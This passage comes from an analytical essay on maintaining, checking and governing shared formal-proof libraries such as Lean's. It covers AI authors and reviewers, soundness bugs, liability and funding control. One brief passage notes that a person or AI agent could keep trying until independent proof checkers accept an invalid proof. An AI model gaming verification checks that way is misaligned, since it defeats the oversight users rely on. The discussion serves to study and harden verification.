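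Morrison said in February that they had never launched it. The deletion rule looks drastic given Lean Pool's experience. One upgrade there broke 44 of the 59 projects then in the archive and another broke hardly any, so a library with this rule might lose almost nothing one month and a large part of its contents the next. thequantummilkman would prefer to keep the broken theorems, mark their proofs as unfinished and have an AI repair them.

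Lean Pool contains 211 projects with a total of 3.2 million lines of code. People wrote 70 of the projects, AI wrote 102, and the rest are mixed. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer replace most human review, although maintainers oversee what goes in. The AI reviewer looks for problems such as formal statements that don't match what the author says they mean, missing credit and duplicate definitions. It approved most submissions, but nobody independently checked whether its decisions were correct.

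The early AI reviews cost a median of 20 cents each, and 285 of them cost $309 in total. The median for a newer version of the service was $89, but that figure covers only six reviews and assumes list prices for computing. The archive later redesigned the review service and then paused it. Ilin wrote one page of the paper that describes this, and AI produced almost all of the rest, including the tables of upgrade failures and review costs.

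In Tau Ceti, a library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are developing with outside partners, people decide which mathematics to include and write the rules for reviewing it. AI agents write the definitions and proofs, and other AI agents review every change against the rules, with instructions to look for faults. In September, Tau Ceti had about 1.5 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.3 million. The project also archives its AI reviews, so researchers will be able to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

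AI reviewers may miss the same mistakes that AI authors make. Suppose an author gets one definition in ten wrong and a reviewer misses a fifth of the mistakes. If the two err independently, 2% of the definitions enter the library with a mistake. If they misunderstand the same things, the figure could be close to 10%. Using models from different companies would probably help, but not where they all learned the same error from the same textbook.

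Palomar, another Lean FRO project, is a registry of results rather than a shared library. Terence Tao, announcing it in *Palomar*, explained that even a finished Lean proof can be hard for outsiders to judge because they have to confirm that Lean accepts it, that the author hasn't added convenient axioms, and that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Palomar runs the first two checks with software and uses automated review for the third. The Lean FRO says Palomar then publishes the exact statement, the libraries it relies on and the review comments for a fixed version of the code.

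| Library | Who writes it | Who decides what goes in | When Lean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, who must disclose AI use | Human maintainers | The community repairs it |
| Merely true (never launched) | Mostly AI | Automatic checks alone | Maintainers delete broken files |
| Lean Pool | People and AI | Automatic checks, AI review and maintainers | AI agents repair it |
| Tau Ceti | AI | AI reviewers, under human goals and rules | AI agents repair it |
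| Palomar | People and AI | Proof checkers and automated review | Authors resubmit |

A regulator could use something like Palomar to see exactly which statement a hospital had proved and which version of the battery model the proof relied on. But nobody at Palomar would update the proof, so the hospital would also need a library whose steward does repairs.

### What AI leaves for people to pay for

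AI could save a steward a lot of work, but it could also bring in more contributions than the steward can review properly. For example, the steward with one reviewer has 1,600 hours of that reviewer's time a year, of which 600 go to repairs and the rest to 100 contributions at ten hours each. If AI agents did all the repairs, the reviewer could handle 160 contributions. If they also did half the work of each review, the reviewer could handle 320. But if AI made contributions so easy to write that 1,000 arrived, the reviewer would have only 1.6 hours for each, about a third of the five hours each review would still need.

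The computing required looks manageable so far. Anne Baanen, a Mathlib maintainer, expected an AI-written library to need a lot of powerful machines, and another user in Buzzard's discussion worried that it would outgrow mathematicians' own computers. Building all of Lean Pool takes 14.3 hours of processor time, compared with 9.4 for Mathlib, but only about 10% more time per line. But the build needs 20 gigabytes of memory, nearly three times as much as Mathlib and more than many laptops have.

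Careful AI review could cost more than the machines. Reviewing 150 changes a week at $89 each would cost about $690,000 a year, roughly what two of the Lean FRO's engineers cost under Gerko's gift. At 20 cents each, it would cost $1,560. The $690,000 estimate is probably too high for Mathlib, where most changes are much smaller than a Lean Pool project, and computing prices may fall. But a steward that needed thorough reviews would still have to pay for them, and each user would still have reason to let the others cover the cost.

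Buzzard and Chris Henson disagreed about how much human work would remain. Buzzard thought people would need to check the important definitions but that this wouldn't take long. Henson, who mostly reviews computer science, said that checking a definition written with AI took him considerable effort. They may disagree because they work in different subjects. A reviewer can compare a formal definition of an elliptic curve with the standard one in textbooks. But "usable energy" may mean different things to two battery manufacturers, and a reviewer might have to ask both what they mean.

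World models will therefore probably be closer to Henson's experience, and a steward will still have to pay people who know the equipment. Fewer people may also have the skill to review them. Srinivas pointed out that people learn to recognise bad definitions by working in a subject, so a community that leaves the writing to AI may lose its ability to fix AI's mistakes. Chris Birkbeck worried that nobody would tidy up results already in an AI library, partly because they would get little credit for it.

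A steward could save its reviewers' time by letting a program merge changes that replace one proof with another but leave every definition and theorem statement alone, once the kernel accepts them and tests show that they don't slow the library down. Mathlib has a cautious version of this in its "easy" label, which puts small changes where reviewers will see them first. A person still approves each labeled change, and the label is not for changes that add a definition or alter an existing definition or theorem statement.

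A human reviewer would check new definitions, and the steward could limit how many there are by choosing in advance what to model, as people do for Tau Ceti. If 900 of the 1,000 contributions changed only proofs, the reviewer would have 16 hours for each of the other 100, enough to find out who measured the value of 0.9, on which cells and at what temperature.

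## Who answers when a shared model or proof checker is wrong

A reviewer with 16 hours for each model will still miss some errors, and the kernel that checks the proofs can also have errors. Lean's users saw several kernel errors in the summer of 2026, when people began using AI to look for them.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a soundness bug, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

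skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug publicly. The developers proposed a fix an hour later. The release notes from Lean (2026) give the same date for the corrected version, 4.32.2. Nobody could have triggered the bug by writing an ordinary proof, so honest work was probably safe, and Mathlib passes the current kernel.

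nanoda accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug of its own. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it, but the version that checked Kumar's proof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the Lean kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design.

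If two checkers each accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. That estimate works for accidental mistakes, but it is too low when a person or an AI agent keeps trying until both checkers accept a bad proof.

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). The August release notes (Lean, 2026) list 12 kernel changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including both July bugs, and a sixth may also fix one.

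Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another error, this one outside the kernel. One of Lean's text functions gave a different answer when compiled, which made it possible to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof used an optional command that makes Lean rely on its compiler as well as its kernel. Lean lists this extra assumption on request, so a careful reader could have spotted it. The developers merged the main repair about three hours after the report and finished the rest in five days.

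Other proof assistants have the same problem. People used AI to find bugs in Rocq in early 2026, and Rocq's developers keep a public file of critical bugs with the versions each affects. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson, Isabelle's creator, declined to gloat about Lean because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In 2015, for example, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described how a circular set of definitions had made it possible to prove a contradiction in Isabelle.

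### An hour to fix, weeks to announce

Lean's users waited much longer for a formal warning than for the repair. On 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) warned a public security mailing list about the Collatz bug. Brossard pointed out that Lean had no security policy file and had not switched on GitHub's private reporting, so anyone who found a dangerous bug had no obvious way to report it in confidence. Brossard also wrote that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2, released five days earlier, did.

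Brossard requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws that many companies' scanning tools rely on. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) appeared on 20 August, 23 days after the fix, with a severity score of 6.8 out of 10. The entry for Hulin's bug, OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), took 33 days. It lists 4.32.2 as the first safe version, but according to Lean's own notes the fix was in 4.32.1.

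Lean's developers considered turning on private reporting in April 2023, after someone with an automatic bug-finding tool contacted them. In the discussion (Böving, Ullrich and colleagues, 2023), Sebastian Ullrich was unimpressed because the tool had raised identical issues with 800 other projects. Eric Wieser thought they should turn the feature on even if they ignored the reports.

A written policy might not have promised users much. Rust's developers assume in their *Security policy* that people trust the code they compile, and they don't count an attack by a malicious project as a vulnerability in Rust. Under that rule, the Collatz bug might not have counted as a vulnerability either. The rule is reasonable for a compiler, but people use a proof checker so that they don't have to trust a proof's author. A steward's policy should therefore cover malicious proofs and commit the steward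 to announcing soundness bugs where a hospital's safety engineer will see them.

### Thirty-six checkers

Lean's developers responded by investing in other checkers. In its roadmap to February 2027, the Lean FRO promises a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel or with an alternative, and a "paranoid" setting that uses every kernel shipped with Lean. It also plans to look for more bugs alongside AI research teams with access to next-generation models.

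Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares 36 checkers, some of which are variants of one another. In late November, 15 of them, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test collection. Another 12 accepted none but crashed, ran out of time or declined to answer at least once. The other nine each accepted between one and six invalid proofs. The collection contains only known kinds of error, so a perfect score doesn't rule out errors of a new kind.

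Rechecking a proof takes little computing time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest alternative needs 63 seconds. A regulator could run a hospital's proof through several checkers at almost no cost, if someone kept them all up to date.

### Errors that no checker can catch

A guarantee can also fail when every checker works perfectly:

| Where the error is | Example | Who could notice | Remedy |
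|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The kernel accepts a proof that a battery never runs down | Developers and people who use other checkers | Fix the checker and rerun the proofs |
| Definition or model | The library gives 0.9 as the minimum efficiency, but the cells it describes can fall to 0.85 | Somebody with new measurements | Correct the figure and warn everyone who used it |
| User's belief that the model fits | The figure is right, but a pumping station runs its battery at −15 °C | The station's engineers | Find a model for cold batteries |

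After a checker is fixed, most proofs written in good faith will pass again without changes. Correcting a model is more disruptive, because some conclusions drawn from the old version may turn out to be false.

A mismatch between a model and the real system can affect a whole industry. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack disclosed in 2018, let programs read secrets they should not have had access to. The logic of the formal proofs was sound, but Coopersmith (2026), in *Re*, points out that the proofs offered no defence, because real processors did things that the models of them left out.

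### What "verified" meant in libcrux

Users can struggle to tell what a proof covers, as a dispute about the cryptographic library libcrux shows. Libcrux comes from Cryspen, the company of HACL* researcher Karthikeyan Bhargavan. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a consultancy run by the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, publicly reported a series of bugs in libcrux and related libraries.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The recent bugs were in unverified parts, such as a wrapper around HACL* code and a fallback for certain processors. Bhargavan admitted introducing the fallback bug. Cryspen's documentation listed which parts had proofs, and users also had to trust the compilers and other tools. Bhargavan added that libcrux was an early release and that no amount of verification removes the need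 for testing. Even in HACL*, Bhargavan wrote, the team had twice found errors in the specifications it was proving code against.

Kobeissi then looked inside the verified parts. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses another name for Cryspen, describes a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for encryption that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, a program should calculate

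$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{\,d-1}}{2^{\,d}} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Adding half of the divisor makes the result round to the nearest whole number. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for shrinking a number but not for expanding it. With d = 4, it expanded 0 to 104.

The code that users ran had the correct constant, so this error put nobody's messages at risk. But no valid proof could have shown that the code matched the specification. According to Symbolic, nobody noticed because the build settings made the checker accept that part without a proof, while the status page listed it as verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified before the developers merge any change. Symbolic replied that it had searched the repository and found no automatic test that turned on the slowest proofs.

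*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) raises the total to 13 bugs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ in how clearly they document what they have proved and whether they run the proofs automatically. Cryspen fixed two of the later findings in March, according to Symbolic Software (2026).

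The two sides also disagreed about how to warn users. Symbolic accuses Cryspen of blocking its GitHub account, closing its proposed fixes and later merging the same fixes under the chief executive's name. Kobeissi tried to publish warnings through RustSec, a database of security flaws in Rust packages, but its maintainers blocked him. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi had not acted proportionately or in good faith. Cryspen filed its own warnings in March. The flyingpenguin post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan's admission that "we did not do great with these advisories."

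Bhargavan's claim is defensible if "verified code" means only the code that runs, since all four disputed errors were in specifications or proofs. But users rely on the word "verified" because they assume somebody has checked the code against the right specification. A steward could prevent much of this confusion by having software generate the status page from the proofs the checker ran. Such a page would have shown the skipped proof, and the first attempt to complete that proof would have exposed the constant.

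### Charts, mushrooms and swimming pools

Open-source developers try to settle in advance, through their licences, who pays for such errors. The MIT and Apache 2 licences that cover ARIA's tools offer no warranty and exclude the developers' liability. NIST does much the same for its reference data. But a patient who is hurt when a hospital's battery fails never accepted any licence, and British businesses can't exclude liability for deaths or injuries that their negligence causes.

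American courts have had to decide whether published technical information is a product, whose seller can be liable for a defect without having been careless. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated a chart for landing at Las Vegas as a defective product after a fatal crash. The chart's drawings from above and from the side appeared to have the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three.

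The same court went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). A cargo plane had hit a mountain in Alaska, killing six people. Jeppesen had accurately reproduced the US government's landing procedure, but the procedure was faulty. The court upheld Jeppesen's liability anyway, because the company had turned the government's data into a product and sold it.

The same court set a limit in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat needed liver transplants. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. They treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

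A battery model that an engineer runs is more like one of Jeppesen's charts than a book about mushrooms. But strict liability generally applies to commercial sellers, and Jeppesen sold its charts, so the steward of a free library would have a good defence against it. The steward could still be sued for negligence. In 1996, New Jersey's highest court held the American Association of Blood Banks liable for negligent blood-testing standards. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington state court upheld a verdict against a pool industry association whose diving board standard had contributed to a teenager's paralysis. The association later filed for bankruptcy protection.

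### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and manufacturers can't avoid this liability by contract.

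The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, an injured person can claim from the company but not from the software's developers. Software supplied by a non-profit is normally exempt, but charging for it removes the exemption. The dual licence that would let a steward charge firms for a battery model could therefore also make the steward liable for the model's errors.

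It is less clear whether a world model is software. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and it counts the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software" as information. A table of efficiencies looks like information, while a model that runs inside a battery's controller looks like software. European courts may draw a line similar to the one American courts have drawn between aeronautical charts, which they treat as products, and the contents of a mushroom guide, which they do not.

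The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give lasting support to open-source products intended for commercial use. Stewards must keep a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if they take part in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. Manufacturers have had to report such vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The article on stewards, like most of the Act, applies from 11 December 2027.

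If the Lean FRO or its successor counts as a steward under the Act, it will have to write the kind of policy Brossard found missing. The Act would do little for the battery model, though, because a wrong efficiency figure is not a cybersecurity flaw.

### Six minutes short

Suppose a firm sells a clinic a backup battery that holds 100 kilowatt-hours. Using the library's minimum efficiency of 0.9, the firm proves that the battery can supply 50 kilowatts for at least 100 × 0.9 / 50 = 1.8 hours, or 108 minutes. But the library's figure is wrong. The cells' efficiency can fall to 0.85 even at the documented ages and temperatures, so the battery may last only 102 minutes. During a power cut, the battery runs out after 102 minutes, and a patient is injured in the six minutes when the clinic expected to still have power.

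The firm is the most exposed to liability. In the EU, the patient could claim from it without proving that it was careless, and the firm could not avoid liability by pointing to the library's licence. In the United States, its position would resemble Jeppesen's in Alaska, since it turned somebody else's wrong data into a product. Whether the clinic could recover its lost income would depend on its contract with the firm, because the European directive compensates only people.

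The steward would probably be exempt in the EU if it is a non-profit that gives the model away. In the United States, the patient could argue that the steward had been careless, as in the pool and blood cases. Much would depend on what the steward knew. If it had received measurements of 0.85 and told nobody, it would have a weak defence. If it had published a dated correction, as NIST does for its formulas, a firm that ignored the correction would look more at fault than the steward.

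The reviewer who approved the figure of 0.9 might also worry about being sued. In the United States, a federal law protects unpaid volunteers of non-profits from most claims for ordinary negligence, but not the organisation or its paid staff. The laboratory that measured the cells could also be sued, though it may have correctly reported results from a different batch.

If the firm had instead installed the battery in an unheated shed at −15 °C, outside the documented range, the firm would have been responsible for the error. A steward therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to state a model's assumptions clearly.

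### Would liability pay for upkeep?

If each of 20 firms faces a 1% chance every year of a £2m claim because of an error in a shared model, each has an expected cost of £20,000 a year. A specialist could halve the risk by rechecking the model's figures for £15,000 a year. That would save each firm £10,000 a year, so no firm would pay for it alone, although together they would save £200,000. Liability gives the firms a reason to care about upkeep, but each can still leave the others to pay for it.

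Making the steward liable instead would remove the free riding, since one organisation would bear all the risk. But the steward's expected cost would be £400,000 a year, more than the seL4 Foundation's revised budget for 2025, and still £200,000 after the recheck. A non-profit with little money would probably close the library or refuse to include anything dangerous. The firms would then maintain private models that nobody else could inspect. It seems better to hold companies that sell products liable and exempt unpaid stewards, which is roughly what the EU has chosen to do.

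Insurers could overcome the firms' free riding. An insurer that covered ten of the 20 firms would avoid £100,000 of expected claims each year if it paid for the £15,000 recheck, so it would gain even if no other insurer contributed. Faulty electrical equipment was causing fires in the 1890s, so American fire insurers similarly backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. But one error in a shared model can affect everyone who uses it. If all 20 firms had to pay in the same year, claims would total £40m, so an insurer would probably cap its cover or refuse to insure against errors in the library.

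A steward that sells tests of each buyer's own cells could also sell assurance with them. It would run the proofs for a fixed version of the model through several checkers and accept liability up to an agreed limit. The European directive makes such a business easier to start, because a manufacturer can agree not to recover compensation from a small software supplier.

The steward should keep this work in a separate company with its own insurance, so that a large claim against the company would not shut down the library. The contracts should also require the company to report every error it finds to the library. Otherwise only its customers would get the corrected 0.85, while everyone else would keep using 0.9.

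## Control by one funder or by a neutral body

A company that sells assurance on a shared model can promise to report every error it finds, but the promise means little if the same company decides which corrections the library accepts. Control of a library consists of at least five powers, and different people can hold them:

- paying for the work
- accepting or refusing changes
- setting the roadmap, meaning what the maintainers work on next
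- owning the name, the website and the servers
- leaving with a complete copy and carrying on elsewhere

An open licence gives everybody the last of these five powers, the power to copy the library and develop it separately. Programmers call such a copy a fork, and the threat of one is supposed to restrain whoever holds the other four powers.

### What it costs to leave

A fork of an ordinary program may run for years with little attention. A fork of a formal library may need repairs each time the proof assistant changes. Suppose N firms have overcome free riding and split a library's yearly upkeep k equally. If m of them leave and maintain their own copy to the same standard, each leaver's bill rises by

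$$\frac{k}{m}-\frac{k}{N}.$$

If the annual upkeep k is £300,000 and 20 firms share it equally, each pays £15,000. If five leave and maintain their own copy, they pay £60,000 each, so they would gain by leaving only if the steward cost each of them more than £45,000 a year. The 15 who stay would pay £20,000 each. If AI agents cut the upkeep to £100,000, leaving would cost each of the five only an extra £15,000, which would make their threat to leave more believable.

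Users of a world-model library need to agree on one version, so money is only part of the difficulty. If the fork's maintainers redefine "usable energy" to leave out the last tenth of the charge, theorems about the old definition no longer apply. A regulator that has approved one library may also refuse proofs based on the other. A hospital could then copy everything and still be unable to use the copy in its safety case.

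### One contract behind the CVE list

The CVE list, the catalogue of security flaws where Lean's soundness bugs appeared, depends on agreement in the same way. It gives each known flaw one number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. Anyone can copy the list, but if two organisations issued numbers independently, one flaw could get two numbers.

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE list under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire. CISA extended it at the last minute for 11 months, using an option in the $57.8m contract, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that a few hours earlier, some CVE board members had said they would break away and maintain the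 programme through a new CVE Foundation.

The CVE programme's funding looks safer now. According to an article reposted on longform.social, the board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". daily.dev's summary, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, adds that the programme has reportedly moved to a protected part of the budget, but that the contract is opaque even to board members.

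Control has changed less. In August 2026 CISA was still the CVE programme's only federal sponsor (Government Executive, *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). Two members of Congress had proposed writing the programme into law, with a 15-member board that would include companies, researchers and foreign governments, but the House never voted on their amendment. In September CISA published its own plan, which covers governance and other matters (O'Flaherty, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026). Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge whether the records improve (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026).

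The work of numbering flaws is shared more widely than the funding. More than 530 organisations can assign numbers to flaws within their own areas. In November 2025, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gained the right to supervise some of them, and it wants the same rank as CISA and MITRE. If CISA withdrew, Europeans could probably continue numbering flaws, but someone else would have to pay for the central service. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* also states that MITRE owns the CVE trademark.

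### Who controlled RubyGems

RubyGems.org, run by the non-profit Ruby Central, distributes packages of Ruby code called gems. Volunteers and paid contributors maintained RubyGems and Bundler, the two programs that install the packages. One GitHub account held both the public code for these programs and the controls for the live service, so anyone with full rights over the account had power over both.

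In September 2025 Ruby Central took control of the account. It had several maintainers' rights reduced, restored them six days later, and removed the maintainers altogether on 18 September. Six contributors whom Ruby Central had been paying left.

*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) gives Ruby Central's side. Its author, Richard Schneeman, joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the events. André Arko had resigned from an advisory role and Samuel Giddins from a full-time job, and the two had started a similar project. Ruby Central wanted to end their access to the live service, but its director of open source, Marty Haught, lacked the rights to do so. Schneeman admits that the removals of 18 September went further than anyone intended and that Ruby Central explained them badly. Ruby Central's executive director argued in *Our Stewardship* that an organisation responsible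 for a service that millions of developers use needs a single line of control from the code to the servers.

The six maintainers replied in a joint statement, *We want to move Ruby forward* (Arko, 2025), that Ruby Central had ignored the projects' written policies and that a merger agreement left decisions about the projects to the maintainers. In *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) found no indication that the maintainers had ever agreed to hand over authority. Arko told Brockmeier that Ruby Central could have used GitHub's "Fork" button to get as much control as it wanted.

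The two sides also disagree about whether sponsors demanded Arko's removal. Ruby Central was short of money, partly because the software company Sidekiq had withdrawn $250,000, about 18% of the 2025 budget, in protest at a conference speaker. Arko said he had been told that companies made his removal a condition of sponsorship. Ruby Central denied that any funding depended on it, although one of its board members had written publicly about a deadline after which the organization would lose money. Schneeman quotes a message of 26 August in which Haught planned to speed up Arko's removal. That was nine days before the conference where, according to an anonymous source, Ruby Central received the demand. The plan to remove him therefore probably didn't start at the conference, but sponsors could still have influenced the timing.

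In October, Ruby's core developers took over the code of RubyGems and Bundler, and Ruby Central kept the service. Ruby Central's board later accepted that it should have involved the maintainers (Ruby Central). In 2026 two board members wrote that the organisation was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted with its executive director (Ruby Central). Arko (2026) writes in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that the organisation has lost nine of its ten open-source contributors and that the legal dispute is unresolved.

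The former maintainers now run an alternative server, gem.coop. People can publish packages there under their own names, and it copies everything else from RubyGems.org in real time. Copying the code and packages was easy, but millions of developers still publish and look for packages on RubyGems.org. Sidekiq's founder has since moved his support to individual maintainers, giving $100,000 a year in grants that gem.coop administers free of charge (Perham (2026), in *Coming soon*).

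Mike McQuaid, who tried to mediate, advises projects to argue about governance and money before they have to (McQuaid, in *Ruby Central report reopens wounds over RubyGems repo takeover*). Ruby Central clearly had a right to decide who could run its servers, but nobody had settled who controlled the code. Because the servers and the code were kept in one account, neither side could secure its own part without taking the other's.

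### A licence change and a neutral copy

Terraform is a program that sets up servers and networks from written instructions. In 2023 its developer, HashiCorp, moved future releases from an open-source licence to one that forbids using them in competing products. HashiCorp could do this because outside contributors had signed an agreement giving it broad rights over their code. An organisation that collects such rights so that it can sell licences, as AbsInt and Inria can with CompCert, can also restrict later releases of the library.

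The change did not affect versions that HashiCorp had already released. Companies whose services relied on Terraform copied the last open version and called it OpenTofu, and four of them pledged to pay for 18 developers for at least five years. At the Lean FRO's rates, 18 developers would cost about $6m a year. The Linux Foundation hosts OpenTofu, which joined the foundation's cloud-computing branch, the CNCF, in April 2025 after a majority of its community voted in favour (Masiero, in *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*). IBM has owned HashiCorp since February 2025 (Chizhik, 2026, in *OpenTofu vs Terraform*).

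Even with a working fork, leaving Terraform gets harder over time. Terraform keeps a record of everything it has set up. *OpenTofu vs Terraform*, published by Scalr, one of the fork's backers, reports that OpenTofu handles records from around the time of the split well, but advises testing newer ones. OpenTofu also has its own directory of add-ons. The fork worked because firms that would have lost their business could afford to maintain it, and few companies have that much at stake in a library of battery models.

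### Money and decisions at Mathlib

A donor pays for reviewing at Mathlib through the Mathlib Initiative, but the library's maintainers still decide what goes in. In the discussion that Massot opened when the initiative was announced, Chris Hughes worried that outsiders would assume it was in charge, because it would be the only organisation with "Mathlib" in its name. The concern is reasonable, since a company or journalist looking for someone to speak for Mathlib will probably contact the organisation with a director and a budget.

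Paid reviewers also have influence without extra votes, because the contributions they review first move ahead of those waiting for a volunteer. Since November 2025 the initiative has kept a public list where anyone can ask it for help. It promises to consider every request but not to answer each one, and it closes those outside its scope, so users can see which requests it turns down.

| | Who pays | Who accepts changes | Who sets the roadmap | Who owns the name and servers | Who can leave with a copy |
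|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | CISA | Numbering organisations, each in its own area | CISA and the CVE board | MITRE owns the name and runs the list | Anyone, but a rival would need its own numbers |
| RubyGems.org | Ruby Central's donors | Ruby Central | Ruby Central, with help from sponsors' developers | Ruby Central | Anyone, as gem.coop has done |
| Terraform | IBM | IBM | IBM | IBM | Anyone, but competitors only with old versions |
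| OpenTofu | Companies that build on it | Its maintainers | A technical committee | The Linux Foundation | Anyone |
| Mathlib | Donors, employers and volunteers | Its maintainers | Its maintainers, but the initiative directs its own staff | The community, though the initiative shares the name | Anyone |

### Speed and trust

A single funder can act quickly, although it can also withdraw just as quickly. CISA ended the CVE crisis within hours because it could extend the contract on its own, and ARIA could change its programme's direction without consulting any members. A single funder can also hire one team to design a library as a whole, and users know who is responsible when the library fails.

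Neutral governance makes it easier for competitors to contribute, because none of them has to fear that another will change the terms. A neutral body can also take over a project when a funder leaves, provided it has enough money. The body responsible for seL4 did not have enough when CSIRO withdrew.

Shared control is slower, as the Modelica Association's two rounds of voting on its bylaws show. Fixed rules can also become outdated. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helps oversee the CVE programme at CISA, warned that a law specifying who sits on the programme's boards could make it harder to bring in people who understand AI.

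Large members can also buy influence in a non-profit, so its neutrality depends on its rules for choosing who runs it. Under the seL4 Foundation's founding proposal, each premium member appointed one person to the board, while all the general members together elected one. Ten general members paying $20,000 each would have contributed twice as much as one premium member but still shared a single seat. A separate committee, made up mainly of people with the right to change the code, made the technical decisions, so companies could buy a say in the budget but not directly in the code. In Ruby Central's new sponsorship scheme, developers from member companies help set priorities. Arko points out that two of the five board members work for sponsors, and that existing directors choose the new ones.

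There is little evidence on whether foundations keep projects alive. In 2018 Javier Cánovas Izquierdo and Jordi Cabot examined how 89 software foundations work, but they did not compare the survival of projects with and without one. In 2021 Likang Yin and colleagues studied more than 200 projects in the Apache foundation's incubator, where new projects either graduate or retire. After eight months, records of who had written code and exchanged emails predicted the outcome with more than 90% accuracy. All these projects had the same foundation's support, so that support alone wasn't enough. Comparing them with outside projects would be difficult, because foundations tend to accept projects that already have several supporters.

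### A safety library paid for by an AI company

Suppose an AI company pays £240,000 of a library's £300,000 upkeep and wants approval for a system that will run a hospital's battery. The hospital must have 42 kilowatt-hours in reserve after an hour. Under the library's model, this is guaranteed if the minimum efficiency is 0.9, but not if it is corrected to 0.85. The company would therefore gain from every month that the correction waits for review.

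AI companies already give money to the Lean FRO, which is less worrying because anybody who suspects Lean's kernel can use a different checker.

The power to accept changes is the easiest power to separate from funding. The company's employees could propose changes to the battery model but not approve or reject them. The library would also need a way around a maintainer who ignores a report. CVE has the same problem, since software vendors can assign the numbers for flaws in their own products. MITRE therefore accepts requests directly from both vendors and people who find flaws. CISA has announced a pilot that would give selected AI companies a larger role in CVE by letting them assign numbers to flaws they find with their own models.

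Influence over the roadmap is harder to spot. The company could pay for excellent models of batteries at 20 °C and never fund any at −15 °C, where its system performs badly. A public list of requests, like the Mathlib Initiative's, would show what it had passed over. The maintainers should also control part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, so that they can fund models the company doesn't want.

A separate body should own the library's name, because the owner decides which version is official. It should also own the servers, because the company could otherwise see from their logs which proofs a regulator or rival was checking. The regulator would still be wise to run its checks on its own machines.

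None of these rules stops the company from threatening to withdraw its money. The remaining £60,000 would not pay for one reviewer. The company could remove the threat by paying three years' support (£720,000) in advance into an account that another organisation controls. Sharing the bill among several AI companies would also help, since each would want to catch a model that favoured a competitor. But the companies might all prefer a lenient model, so hospitals, insurers and others whom a failure would harm need votes as well.

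Finally, somebody outside the company should be able to take over. To test this, a national laboratory could rebuild its own copy each year and make one realistic change to it. Testing a core library of 20 components would cost £80,000 a year at the earlier estimate of £4,000 a component, so the laboratory might test five a year and cover them all in four years.
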